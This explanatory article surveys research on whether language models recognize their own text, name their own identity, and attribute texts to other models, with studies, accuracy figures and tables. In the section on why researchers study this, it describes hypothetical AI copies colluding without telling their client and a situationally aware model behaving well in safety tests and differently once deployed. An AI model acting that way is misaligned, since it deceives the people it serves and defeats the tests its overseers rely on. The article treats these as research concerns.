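# Language models recognizing their own text and their own identity

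## What does it mean for a language model to recognize its own text or know which model it is?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Own-text recognition, which papers usually call self-recognition, is a model's ability to distinguish text it generated from text written by people or other models. Self-identification is its ability to state correctly which model it is or which company made it. People can usually do the equivalent of both from memory, but a language model usually cannot because of the way it works.

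### How a model writes, and what it keeps

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text available to it, called its context, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

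Training sets the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, and writing a reply does not change them. The weights therefore hold no record of what the model wrote, and the context is no longer available after the conversation ends. Some products save notes or old chats and paste them into later contexts, where the model reads them like any other text. Without such a record, a model that receives a paragraph it generated yesterday can only use the paragraph's wording, content, punctuation and predictability to recognize it.

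Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) built this condition into an experiment in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They had models write "security questions" whose answers should help a model spot its own reply among others. Each model then answered the questions in a fresh context, with no record of their purpose or of having written any of them. Afterwards, the researchers showed it a question with several answers and asked which was its own.

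Text in a conversation still in progress is a different case. Researchers call text on-policy when the model generated it in the same context where it now reads it. A user or developer can also write the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefill, so the reply may contain words the model didn't generate. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied recognition in this setting, including a kind that appears in the model's probabilities without anyone asking about authorship.

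### Base models and the Assistant

Developers build a chat model in stages, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the model is good at continuing books, news articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model can continue a politician's speech or a quarrel between strangers, and it has no particular character of its own.

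In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting the weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this default character, the Assistant persona, as helpful, honest and harmless. When someone types a question into a chat product, the software puts it in the user's turn and the model generates the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues stress that the Assistant is a character, which makes it a very different type of thing from the network that generates it.

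This makes the word "own" ambiguous. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) instructed Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write one-sentence news summaries as a librarian, a pirate and other characters. He then asked the same model, in its default Assistant persona, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 to claiming the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to claiming the pirate's. The same weights produced both, so the model was wrong about the pirate's summaries if "own" means "from these weights", but right if it means "from this character". Most experiments use the first meaning and avoid the ambiguity by keeping the model in its default persona throughout.

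### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Papers and news reports often run together four things that a model may or may not be able to do:

- recognize its own text ("Did you write this?")
- name the author of any text, whether a person or a model ("Who wrote this?")
- state its own name and maker ("Which model are you?")
- state its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end

A model can have one of these abilities without another. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, could often recognize its own text but did not reliably name itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found it 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries of news articles from those of people and two other models, where guessing would give 50%. Yet Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, list reports of GPT-4 calling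 itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when programmers queried it directly. These observations may come from different versions of GPT-4, so they are weaker evidence than a single experiment would be. The abilities can differ because recognizing a text can draw on habits of writing, whereas a name is a fact that someone has to put into the training data or the context. If nobody does, the model relies on text from the web, which contains many mentions of other models.

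A model can also know which family it belongs to without recognizing its own text. Early experiments gave conflicting results on how well models recognize their own text, so Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models generally knew their own family. But when asked which of the ten had written a text, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing, and about half never picked themselves.

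In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the author of a single text, without a list of candidates. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it named the exact model for only 10.7% of texts across all 34 models in the test. So a Claude model that correctly answers "Anthropic" has not shown that it can tell its own text from another Claude's. Fable 5.2 also identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews, which requires no knowledge of itself.

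A model's knowledge cutoff is a separate matter, and it can refer to three dates: the one the maker declares, the one the model states, and the one researchers measure by finding where its knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measured the third with 1,713 questions about news events. xAI's Grok-4 answered well on events up to late 2024, in line with the company's declared cutoff of November 2024. When asked for its cutoff, however, it gave November 2023, a year too early.

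The four can affect one another. Most of a model's training data predates its release, so outdated knowledge can make it answer wrongly about authorship. In one transcript that Bai and colleagues quote, GPT-5 dismissed a candidate, saying "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real."

### Paired tests, individual tests and judge models

Researchers test own-text recognition in two main ways. In a paired test, they show the model two texts and ask which one it wrote. In an individual test, they show it a single text and ask whether it wrote that text.

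Random guessing scores 50% in a paired test, but the order of the texts can strongly affect the model's choice. Panickssery and colleagues found that when they swapped the order, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs and Llama 2, an older Meta model, did so in 89%. They therefore showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers, which carry more information than the choice alone.

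An individual test is harder because the model has nothing to compare the text with. Its results are also easier to misread, because a model may favor one answer whatever the text. In Panickssery and colleagues' data, GPT-4 rarely said that it had written a text, even when it had, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to say that they had. Such a bias can give a model a high score even if it can't recognize its own text. In the study by Bai and colleagues, each model had written one text in ten, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%.

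One remedy is to ignore the model's answers and compare probabilities. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, counted a success whenever the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after someone else's. If those probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, the model would answer "no" both times, but the comparison would still count as a success. By this measure, the chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its text from human text in three of four collections, while the base version could not do so in any, which suggests the ability comes from post-training.

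A judge model is a language model used to score or compare answers, usually because human graders are slow and expensive. It can work in the same two formats, either picking the better of two answers or rating a single answer from one to five. A developer can use one model as both author and judge, and judge models tend to show self-preference, which means rating their own answers higher than their quality warrants. Self-preference differs from recognition because, as Panickssery and colleagues point out, a model could prefer its own text without recognizing it.

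### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

Much of the work on recognition relies on three measures of how predictable a text is to a given model, all calculated from the probabilities the model computes at each step.

The surprise of a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it before it appeared: S = −ln p. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of zero, and the surprise grows as the probability shrinks.

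Entropy is the expected surprise of the next token. It is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. It equals the sum of each possible token's surprise multiplied by its probability: H = −Σ p ln p. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the likely token has a surprise of about 0.11 nats and the unlikely one about 2.30. The entropy is then 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33 nats. If the split were 50/50, each token would have a surprise of 0.69 nats, so the entropy would also be 0.69.

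The perplexity of a text is the exponential of the average surprise over its tokens. If the model faces the same 90/10 split at every step and the likely token turns up nine times in ten, the average surprise is 0.33 nats, equal to the entropy, and the perplexity is about 1.4. If every choice is 50/50, the perplexity is exactly 2. One can read perplexity as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between at each step.

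These measures bear on authorship because someone else's text need not follow the model's probabilities. If another writer uses the two tokens equally often while the model gives them 90% and 10%, the entropy stays at 0.33 nats, but the average surprise rises to about 1.20 nats and the perplexity to 3.3. A model could use such a gap between surprise and entropy to recognize that a text is not its own.

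Predictability alone cannot establish whether a model wrote a text. Famous passages are also highly predictable to a model because its training data contain them many times. In G.'s experiments, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy on text such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, but still assigned almost no probability to having written it.

### Why researchers study these abilities

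Researchers are interested in self-recognition partly because models now grade other models, in published rankings and in training, and a grader that can spot its own work might favor it. They are also concerned about safety. Davidson and colleagues imagine two copies of one model acting as lawyers for opposite sides of a dispute. If one copy recognized the other, it could predict the other's moves, or start to treat it kindly, without telling its client. Ackerman and Panickssery also warn that copies might collude, and they count recognizing one's own text as an instance of situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running.

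*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, and can recognize which of those stages it is in. It also knows that these facts apply to itself, which philosophers call self-locating knowledge. In the paper's example, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know many facts about GPT-4 without realizing that they describe itself. The worry is that a model that does realize this could behave well in a safety test because it recognizes the test, then behave differently once in use.

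Researchers disagree on where own-text recognition belongs in this scheme. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as recognizing one's own traces without contextual memory and classifies it as self-awareness, reserving the term "situational" for knowledge of the surroundings.

Recognition in any of these senses implies nothing about consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns against confusing situational awareness, which behavior can reveal, with awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the word. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the same model generated the text and is now judging it, and they do not claim that the model has any notion of itself. A high score shows only that a model's answers track where a text came from.

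## Can a model pick out text that it wrote?

Many models can pick out their own text when comparing it with a text by a person or a weaker model. In harder conditions they do only modestly well. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models against one another. They estimated that, when the other text comes from an equally strong model, the average model is right about 60% of the time if it sees both texts and 54% if it sees only one. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

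Earlier researchers reported results ranging from clear success to complete failure. Much of the disagreement comes from how they designed their tests, especially whose text they compared with the model's own.

### The first results

Panickssery and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. They took 2,000 news articles from the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article came with a summary written by a person, and the researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write their own. They standardized the punctuation and capital letters so that formatting would not reveal the author. In the paired test, the model saw the article and two summaries of it.

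GPT-4's accuracy of 73.5% was well above chance, but the other two models were close to guessing. On average, GPT-4 gave its own summary a probability of 0.67 for BBC articles and 0.75 for the rest. GPT-3.5 managed 0.54 and 0.48, and Llama 2 about 0.51 for both. (GPT-3.5 passed 90% only after the researchers trained it on 500 examples of the task.)

All three models were best at telling their own summaries from those written by humans. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's.

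Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller test from the year before had a different result. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) showed models pairs of ten-sentence fables. GPT-4 was right less than half the time, and GPT-3.5 did better.

### When the other author is a person

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recognize their own text as part of their Situational Awareness Dataset, a large collection of questions about what models know about themselves and their circumstances. A model reads the opening of a text written by a person and continues it. The researchers then show the model its continuation beside the person's and ask which one it wrote, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. Ackerman and Panickssery report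 that several of the larger models succeeded and that the smallest Llama 2 chat model failed.

Li and colleagues reused these tasks in AwarenessBench, with openings of 128 characters and 1,200 trials. In each trial, the model first sees one text labeled "ENTITY 1" and one labeled "ENTITY 2". The model wrote one of them and a person wrote the other. In half of the design, the model has to say which entity it is. In the other half, it sees two new texts and has to match each to an entity. A model can do this matching by comparing the new texts with the labeled ones, without knowing anything about itself, so a score that combines both halves may overstate self-knowledge.

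AwarenessBench tests 18 models on 15 abilities, including recognizing their own text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on all 15. On most of them, the average model was 22% to 46% of the way from chance to a perfect score, which would mean 61% to 73% accuracy on a choice between two options. Li and colleagues presented the benchmark in July 2026, but its newest models date from August 2025.

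Three people who tried the recognition task in a pilot all scored 100%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since a person may remember what they wrote.

A more serious drawback of using human text as the comparison is that a model can pass the test just by recognizing machine writing in general. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, asked 15 models whether a human or a machine had written each of a set of texts, 1,000 by people and 1,000 by each of the 15 models. The models from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time on average, largely because they called almost everything human. The models from 2026 were right 93.7% of the time. A high score against human text is therefore much weaker evidence of self-recognition in a 2026 model than it was in GPT-4.

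Yuan and colleagues also checked whether models detect their own text as machine-written more easily than text by other models. Ji and colleagues (2025) had reported such an advantage in six models. In Yuan and colleagues' larger study, some models had a small advantage and others a small disadvantage, with no consistent pattern. The models were asked whether a human or a machine wrote the text, not whether they wrote it themselves, so this result does not show that models cannot recognize their own text. It does suggest that a model's own writing does not look especially machine-like to it.

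### When the other author is a model

Davidson and colleagues used no human text. Their ten models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model wrote 500 security questions. Many required an arbitrary choice, such as picking any person, object or concept and describing three of its attributes. These questions have no correct answer, but a model that could predict its own choices might recognize the answer it would have given.

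All ten models answered a sample of the questions, and the researchers discarded answers that gave away a model's name or maker. Each model then had to find its own answer among two, three or five. Random guessing would succeed 50%, 33% or 20% of the time, so the researchers needed a common scale to compare the results. They assumed that a model gives each answer a random score and picks the answer with the highest score. The scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for other models' answers and X for the model's own, where X measures how well the model recognizes its own answers.

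If X is 0, the model is guessing. With two answers to choose from, its accuracy is Φ(X/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A model with X = 1 would be right 76% of the time with two answers and 49% of the time with five, so the scale treats those accuracies as equally good. For many of the models, the three versions gave similar results after conversion, which supports the assumption.

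Some models scored above chance in every version, and others scored well below it. A model that cannot tell the texts apart should score near 50%, so the models far below chance could tell them apart but were choosing the wrong one. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Apart from GPT-4, the models ranked in a similar order to their order on public leaderboards. The pattern barely changed when the researchers asked which answer a model preferred rather than which it had written. They concluded that the models were looking for the best answer and had shown no general ability to recognize their own.

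A shared standard of quality doesn't fully explain the figures for Opus and GPT-3.5. If both models had applied the same standard, they would have picked Opus's answers equally often, and the rates at which each picked its own answers would add up to 100%. They add up to 118%, so at least one model favored its own answers more than a shared standard would predict. The cause could be a small amount of recognition, or the two models could prefer different kinds of answers.

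If models simply picked the better text as their own, that would also explain much of what Panickssery and colleagues found. GPT-4 was the strongest of their three models, and human raters preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. With this strategy, GPT-4 would score well and Llama 2 would score badly. But GPT-4 should then have done better against Llama 2, the weaker rival, than against GPT-3.5, and it did not.

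St. Amand and colleagues measured how much the rival's strength matters. They collected four kinds of text from their 21 models: summaries of how-to articles, replies to everyday requests, answers to safety-related questions, and computer code. They rated each model's strength by its score on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the stronger model's answer about 64% of the time.

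In paired tests, accuracy averaged 60% when a model and its rival were equally strong, and rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points the model scored above its rival. The average model would therefore be right about 75% of the time against a rival 100 points weaker and about 45% against one 100 points stronger, so two teams could test the same model against different rivals and publish opposite conclusions.

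These researchers also asked the models which text was better, using almost the same wording. Models that often preferred their own text also tended to identify it as theirs. In paired tests, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognized that text, depending on the kind of text.

Quality does not fully explain the results. There were 23 set-ups with an Arena score, counting some models twice because they ran both with and without written reasoning. At equal strength, 21 of the 23 were above 50%, and for 17 the margin was too large to attribute to sampling error. This is the best evidence that some models recognize their own text when they compare it with another model's. It is not proof, because Arena scores reflect the tastes of human voters, and a model might claim its own text because it likes the style more than voters do,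 without recognizing the text as its own.

### Length and other surface cues

In 2024, Ackerman and Panickssery studied what a model relies on when it recognizes its own text. They tested the chat version of Llama 3 8B on two sets of news summaries, on answers drawn from Wikipedia articles, and on continuations from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The comparison texts came from people and from older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In paired tests, the model could tell its own text from human text in all four collections, and from other models' text in all but the continuations.

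The researchers were surprised at how well the model did, and found that it relied partly on length. In three of the collections, its texts were longer than the human ones. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its own text from other chat models' text. It could still tell its text from human text, though usually less well. It improved on the Wikipedia answers, because the human answers there had been longer and length had been a misleading cue.

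It is debatable whether a model that relies on length is cheating. If it has learned that it tends to write long texts, it is using a fact about its own writing, just as a person might recognize an old letter of theirs by its long sentences. The base version of Llama 3 8B offers some support for this view. It failed the paired tests, and on the news summaries it used length the wrong way round, attributing the longer text to someone else. Its answers evidently depended on length, but it had not learned which length was typical of its own text. The chat version had, and Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that it learned this from its own outputs during post-training.

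Davidson and colleagues found other cues of this sort. On some questions a model identified its own answer more than 90% of the time, and those answers often had a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. These cues were specific to particular models, and at most five of the ten models scored above 70% on any one question. Models did no better on questions they had written themselves. Limiting answers to 100 or 250 words did not change the overall pattern, so length cannot explain why the models favored answers from the strongest model.

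Length can also distort results by strengthening a model's bias toward answers in a particular position. Claude 3 Opus tended to choose the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first, and both biases grew stronger as the answers got longer. Davidson and colleagues balanced the order of the answers, which keeps this bias from raising a score, but a model that chooses by position still has less opportunity to show what it can recognize.

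### One text at a time

Accuracy usually falls when a model sees only one text, and *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes this individual test as a bottleneck for recognition. The scores can be hard to interpret, as in the October 2025 study by Bai and colleagues.

The researchers gathered 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Ten models had each written a tenth of each set. The researchers then asked every model whether it had written each text. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

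No model in the study scored higher than the 90% it would get by always answering "no". That answer would be right for the 900 texts by others and wrong only for the model's own 100.

A model can also score below 90% and still have some ability to recognize its own text. Suppose it correctly claims 70 of its own 100 texts and wrongly claims 180 of the other 900. It is right about 70 + 720 = 790 texts, or 79%, which is worse than the 90% it would get by always answering "no". Yet it is far more likely to claim a text that it wrote (70%) than one that it didn't (20%). A fairer score averages the model's accuracy on the two groups. This model gets 70% on its own texts and 80% on the others, an average of 75%, while a model that always says "no" gets 0% and 100%, an average of 50%.

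Scoring below 90% therefore does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which are better evidence. A model's F1 score is high only if it claims a large share of its own texts and a large share of its claims are correct. The imaginary model above would score 40%, and one that always answered "yes" would score 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%.

The models' answers depended more on how readily each model claimed authorship than on the text itself. DeepSeek's model, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost never said they had written a text. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, claimed nearly half of the texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed most of the long ones. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% that a model would get by claiming every text.

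Models may sometimes decline to claim a text out of caution. In one record of its reasoning, GPT-5 leaned toward "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea." GPT-4 was similarly reluctant in the individual test by Panickssery and colleagues. Its average probability of claiming a summary stayed below 0.2 whoever had written it, while Llama 2's was between 0.71 and 0.73 for every author.

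A cautious model may have some ability to recognize its own text even if its answers don't show it. When Ackerman and Panickssery compared the probabilities of "Yes" instead of the answers, the chat version of Llama 3 8B was right 57% and 61% of the time on the two sets of news summaries and 66% on the continuations. It scored 52% on the Wikipedia answers, which is indistinguishable from chance. The base version scored between 48% and 51% on all four. The researchers then found a direction in the chat model's internal activity that controls whether it claims to have written a text.

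Bai and colleagues had the models choose each text's author from a list of all ten. The models did no better than guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. In some of their written reasoning, the models linked those families with high quality. This resembles the habit that Davidson and colleagues had found, except that the models favored authors with a good reputation rather than good answers. The task requires knowledge of nine other models, though, so failing at it is weak evidence about whether a model can recognize its own writing.

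St. Amand and colleagues told the models that they had written half of the texts, and gave equal weight to accuracy on each half, so always answering "no" would score 50% rather than 90%. The table shows their estimates for six models, each against an equally strong rival.

| Model | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
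| Kimi-K2 | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best at recognizing their own text when comparing two texts, but scored close to chance when shown only one. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether these models recognize their own text, depending on which test they used. This difference in format alone can produce much of the disagreement between Panickssery et al. and Bai et al.

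In these tests, the texts appeared inside the user's message. St. Amand and colleagues also placed a single text in the model's own earlier turn, as if the model had just written it, and then asked the model directly whether it had. The text was either the model's own reply or one that someone had put in its place. All twelve models in this part of the analysis scored within five percentage points of chance.

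### Edits to a model's own story

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested whether a model can identify which part of a story it wrote has been changed. A different model usually makes the change. The idea comes from the mirror test for animals, in which a researcher marks an animal's forehead and watches whether it notices the mark in its reflection.

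Across six models and 36,000 stories, the model that wrote a story found another model's edits to it more often than chance would predict. Success varied widely between pairs of models, and model A could be good at spotting B's edits while B was poor at spotting A's. Edits were harder to find in longer stories, and hardest to find near the beginning or end.

Most of the story is still the model's own, so the model can compare the edits with the text around them. This makes the task more like a paired test than an individual one. It also means the model could succeed without recognizing its own writing, since any attentive reader might notice a sentence that breaks a story's tone. Giving the edited stories to a third model could separate the two explanations. If the third model found the edits as often as the author did, the author's success would not come from knowing its own style.

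### Disagreements that the designs do not explain

Some results still conflict even between tests of the same kind. In paired tests, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate on news summaries but below 50% on fables. The type of text may be responsible, since St. Amand and colleagues also saw large differences between types. Qwen 3.0 80B, for example, was about 95% accurate on summaries of how-to articles, higher than on any other type. Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse on code when it reasoned before answering than when it answered at once. Nobody has explained why a model would recognize its summaries but not its stories or its code.

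Three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Kimi-K2, appear in both of the large individual tests. The studies broadly agree on Kimi-K2 and GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 50% and 52% in St. Amand and colleagues' yes-or-no test even after the researchers corrected for bias. The results for GPT-4.1 differ more. In Bai and colleagues' test, it chose from a list of ten authors and named itself every time, whoever had written the text. In St. Amand and colleagues' test it reached 60%, better than its score with two texts, though the researchers could find no clear reason for some of this improvement. Evidently a model that always names itself when choosing from a list can be more discriminating when it answers yes or no.

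The effect of length is also unsettled. Bai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found that performance fell on longer texts, even though a longer text contains more evidence of its author's style and ought to be easier to recognize. The drop in Bai and colleagues' study may have little to do with recognition, because accuracy in their test depends heavily on how often a model answers "yes", and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so far more often on the long texts. That explanation does not apply to Zhu and colleagues' edited stories, but a longer story also has more places where an edit could be.

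The hardest question is whether models that beat chance against similarly strong models recognize their own text or only prefer it. St. Amand and colleagues tried to separate recognition from preference by keeping only pairs of models within 20 Arena points of each other. Some models still scored above chance in some conditions, but too few pairs remained for a firm answer. A more direct approach would be to have each model rate the texts first, then test it only on pairs it rated equally.

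The direct tests of own-text recognition also cover models only up to 2025. Desai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that frontier models can identify an author, human or AI, from a single text, so the older scores may understate what current models can do.

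## Can today's models name the model behind a text?

The best models of late 2026 can nearly always tell which company's model wrote a text if the company is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They do much worse with other companies' models, and they almost never name the exact version of a recent model. The main evidence is a November 2026 study by Desai and colleagues. About a year earlier, models had done no better than chance at picking an author from a list of ten.

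### The test

The researchers gave 34 models from 11 companies the same 75 writing prompts, 25 each for short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The oldest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, came out in September 2024 and the newest, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in October 2026. Each news prompt gave only the topic and length of a real article from October 2026. Excluding a few refusals, the models produced 2,542 texts. News articles were typically about 900 words long, opinion pieces about 1,000 and stories about 2,000.

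Five models served as detectors. Each saw one text at a time, with no list of candidates, no writing samples and no web access. It had to list and quote the features it noticed, link each one to a model, and then name the text's developer, model family and version. Desai and colleagues scored these three answers separately. For a text by Claude Opus 5.5, for example, "Claude Opus 4.8" would be right about the developer and the family but wrong about the version.

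The table shows how often each detector was right. The first two columns of figures split the company score by who made the author model, and the third gives the score for all texts.

| Detector | Company: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Company: other eight | Company: all | Exact model | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% | 31.6% |
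| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% | 27.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

Fable 5.2 got the company wrong for only two of the 973 texts from the three big companies. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98.2% of those companies' opinion pieces in seven languages other than English, including Hindi and Japanese. Longer texts caused trouble in some older tests, but Argon's accuracy rose from 94.7% on texts of 500 to 999 words to about 99% on longer ones. The longer texts also differed in genre, so length may not explain the rise.

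The 99.8% can mislead, because a detector can find nearly all of a company's texts by naming that company too often. Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI", because it credited those two companies with many texts from smaller ones. When it named one of the other eight companies, it was right 79% of the time. These figures would be higher in a collection with fewer texts from small companies.

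Sol named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of all texts, and DeepSeek did so for 99%, much as the models of 2025 had attributed almost everything to GPT or Claude. Answering "OpenAI" every time would have been correct about the company for 11.8% of the texts, slightly more than DeepSeek managed. Sol's failure is odd, since it came out a week after Opus 5.5 and matched it at telling human prose from AI prose in another part of the study. Evidently, being good at detecting AI writing doesn't guarantee that a model can identify which AI wrote it.

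### Why detectors miss the exact version

When the stronger detectors missed the exact model, they tended to name an older one from the same company. Accuracy depended heavily on how long the model that wrote the text had been public. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Its overall score implies that it was right for roughly a quarter of the texts by the seven models released in between.

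The likely reason is that the detectors' training data contained too little identified text from recent models. A model can learn how a particular version writes from web pages that contain its output and mention its name, but such pages build up only after the version is released. Fable 5.2's training data end in June 2026, and 15 of the 24 author models from 2026 came out after that. The other nine were already public, one of them since January, but Fable 5.2 missed them almost as completely, so a few months of exposure is apparently not enough.

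Companies are easier to name than specific models because much of a company's style carries over from one version to the next. Opus 5.5 named OpenAI for 94.7% of Sol's texts and Google for 98.7% of Argon's, although Sol and Argon both came out after Opus 5.5.

The texts may well contain enough information to identify their source more precisely. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of how much ordinary output reveals about its source, cites findings of signals that distinguish even models that differ only in their initial weights or the order of their training data. A program trained on labeled samples could use such signals, but a general-purpose model has to rely on whatever labeled samples happened to be in its training data.

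Desai and colleagues think exposure also helps explain the gap between the three big companies and the other eight, whose models account for less of the AI text in circulation. The same detectors were best at naming human authors whose writing they had probably read before. But some of the gap is probably there because several of the smaller companies' models write like Claude or GPT.

### What gives each company away

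The detectors' explanations describe each company's style in detail. Four of the detectors produced 288,430 observations, which Opus 5.5 grouped into recurring cues. It then labeled every observation with these cues, without seeing which detector had made the observation or which company it pointed to. The researchers added Fable 5.2's observations later, using the same list of cues. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon broadly agreed on the following profiles.

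| Models | Content and style | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | hedged claims; admits gaps in the evidence; aphorisms; clipped dialogue in stories | curly quotation marks; no comma before the "and" in a list |
| Anthropic's Claude | charitable to opposing views; dry wit; quiet endings | spaces around dashes |
| Google's Gemini | stacked adjectives; intensifiers and clichés; invented sources and quotations in news | a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

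Sol and DeepSeek had much vaguer profiles. They identified most of the traits they associated with GPT and Claude in other companies' texts too, which fits their poor scores.

It's hard to know how much these cues contribute to the stronger detectors' accuracy, because a model's explanation of its answer may not match the process that produced it. The profiles are more credible because detectors from different companies agree, although one of those detectors also did the grouping.

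Identification may depend too heavily on punctuation. In one case, Fable 5.2 correctly identified Gemini 3 Flash as the author of a story about two brothers adrift at sea. It cited the story's terse, aphoristic endings and its mixture of curly and straight apostrophes, but wrote that the stylistic habits alone "could fit several models" and that the formatting was much more specific to Gemini. Repeating the test with standardized punctuation, as Panickssery and colleagues did in 2024, would show how much of the 99.8% depends on it.

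### Why Kimi K3 passes for Claude

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each named Claude as the author of at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. They named GPT as the author of most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 and M3.1 Flash.

One possible cause is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The student can pick up the teacher's style along with its skills. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that the outputs of small distilled models contain abstract templates that help identify the teacher. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system called ATLAS to model the writing of each model family. ATLAS attributes a text to the family under which that text is most probable, and it identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tested.

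The timing of reported distillation also fits. Desai and colleagues cite an advisory in which US agencies said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They also cite Anthropic's reports of two campaigns to collect Claude's outputs, one by Moonshot from May to July 2026 and one by Z.ai in June and July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI, which makes Grok, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

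A more mundane explanation is that the detectors did not recognize these models' writing and defaulted to a familiar name. Desai and colleagues tested this in several ways, starting with older releases from the same companies. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6's to Moonshot, but none of Kimi K3's. Since it could recognize the earlier Kimi models, this suggests that Kimi K3 writes differently from them. The argument doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, because Fable 5.2 recognized few texts by any GLM model.

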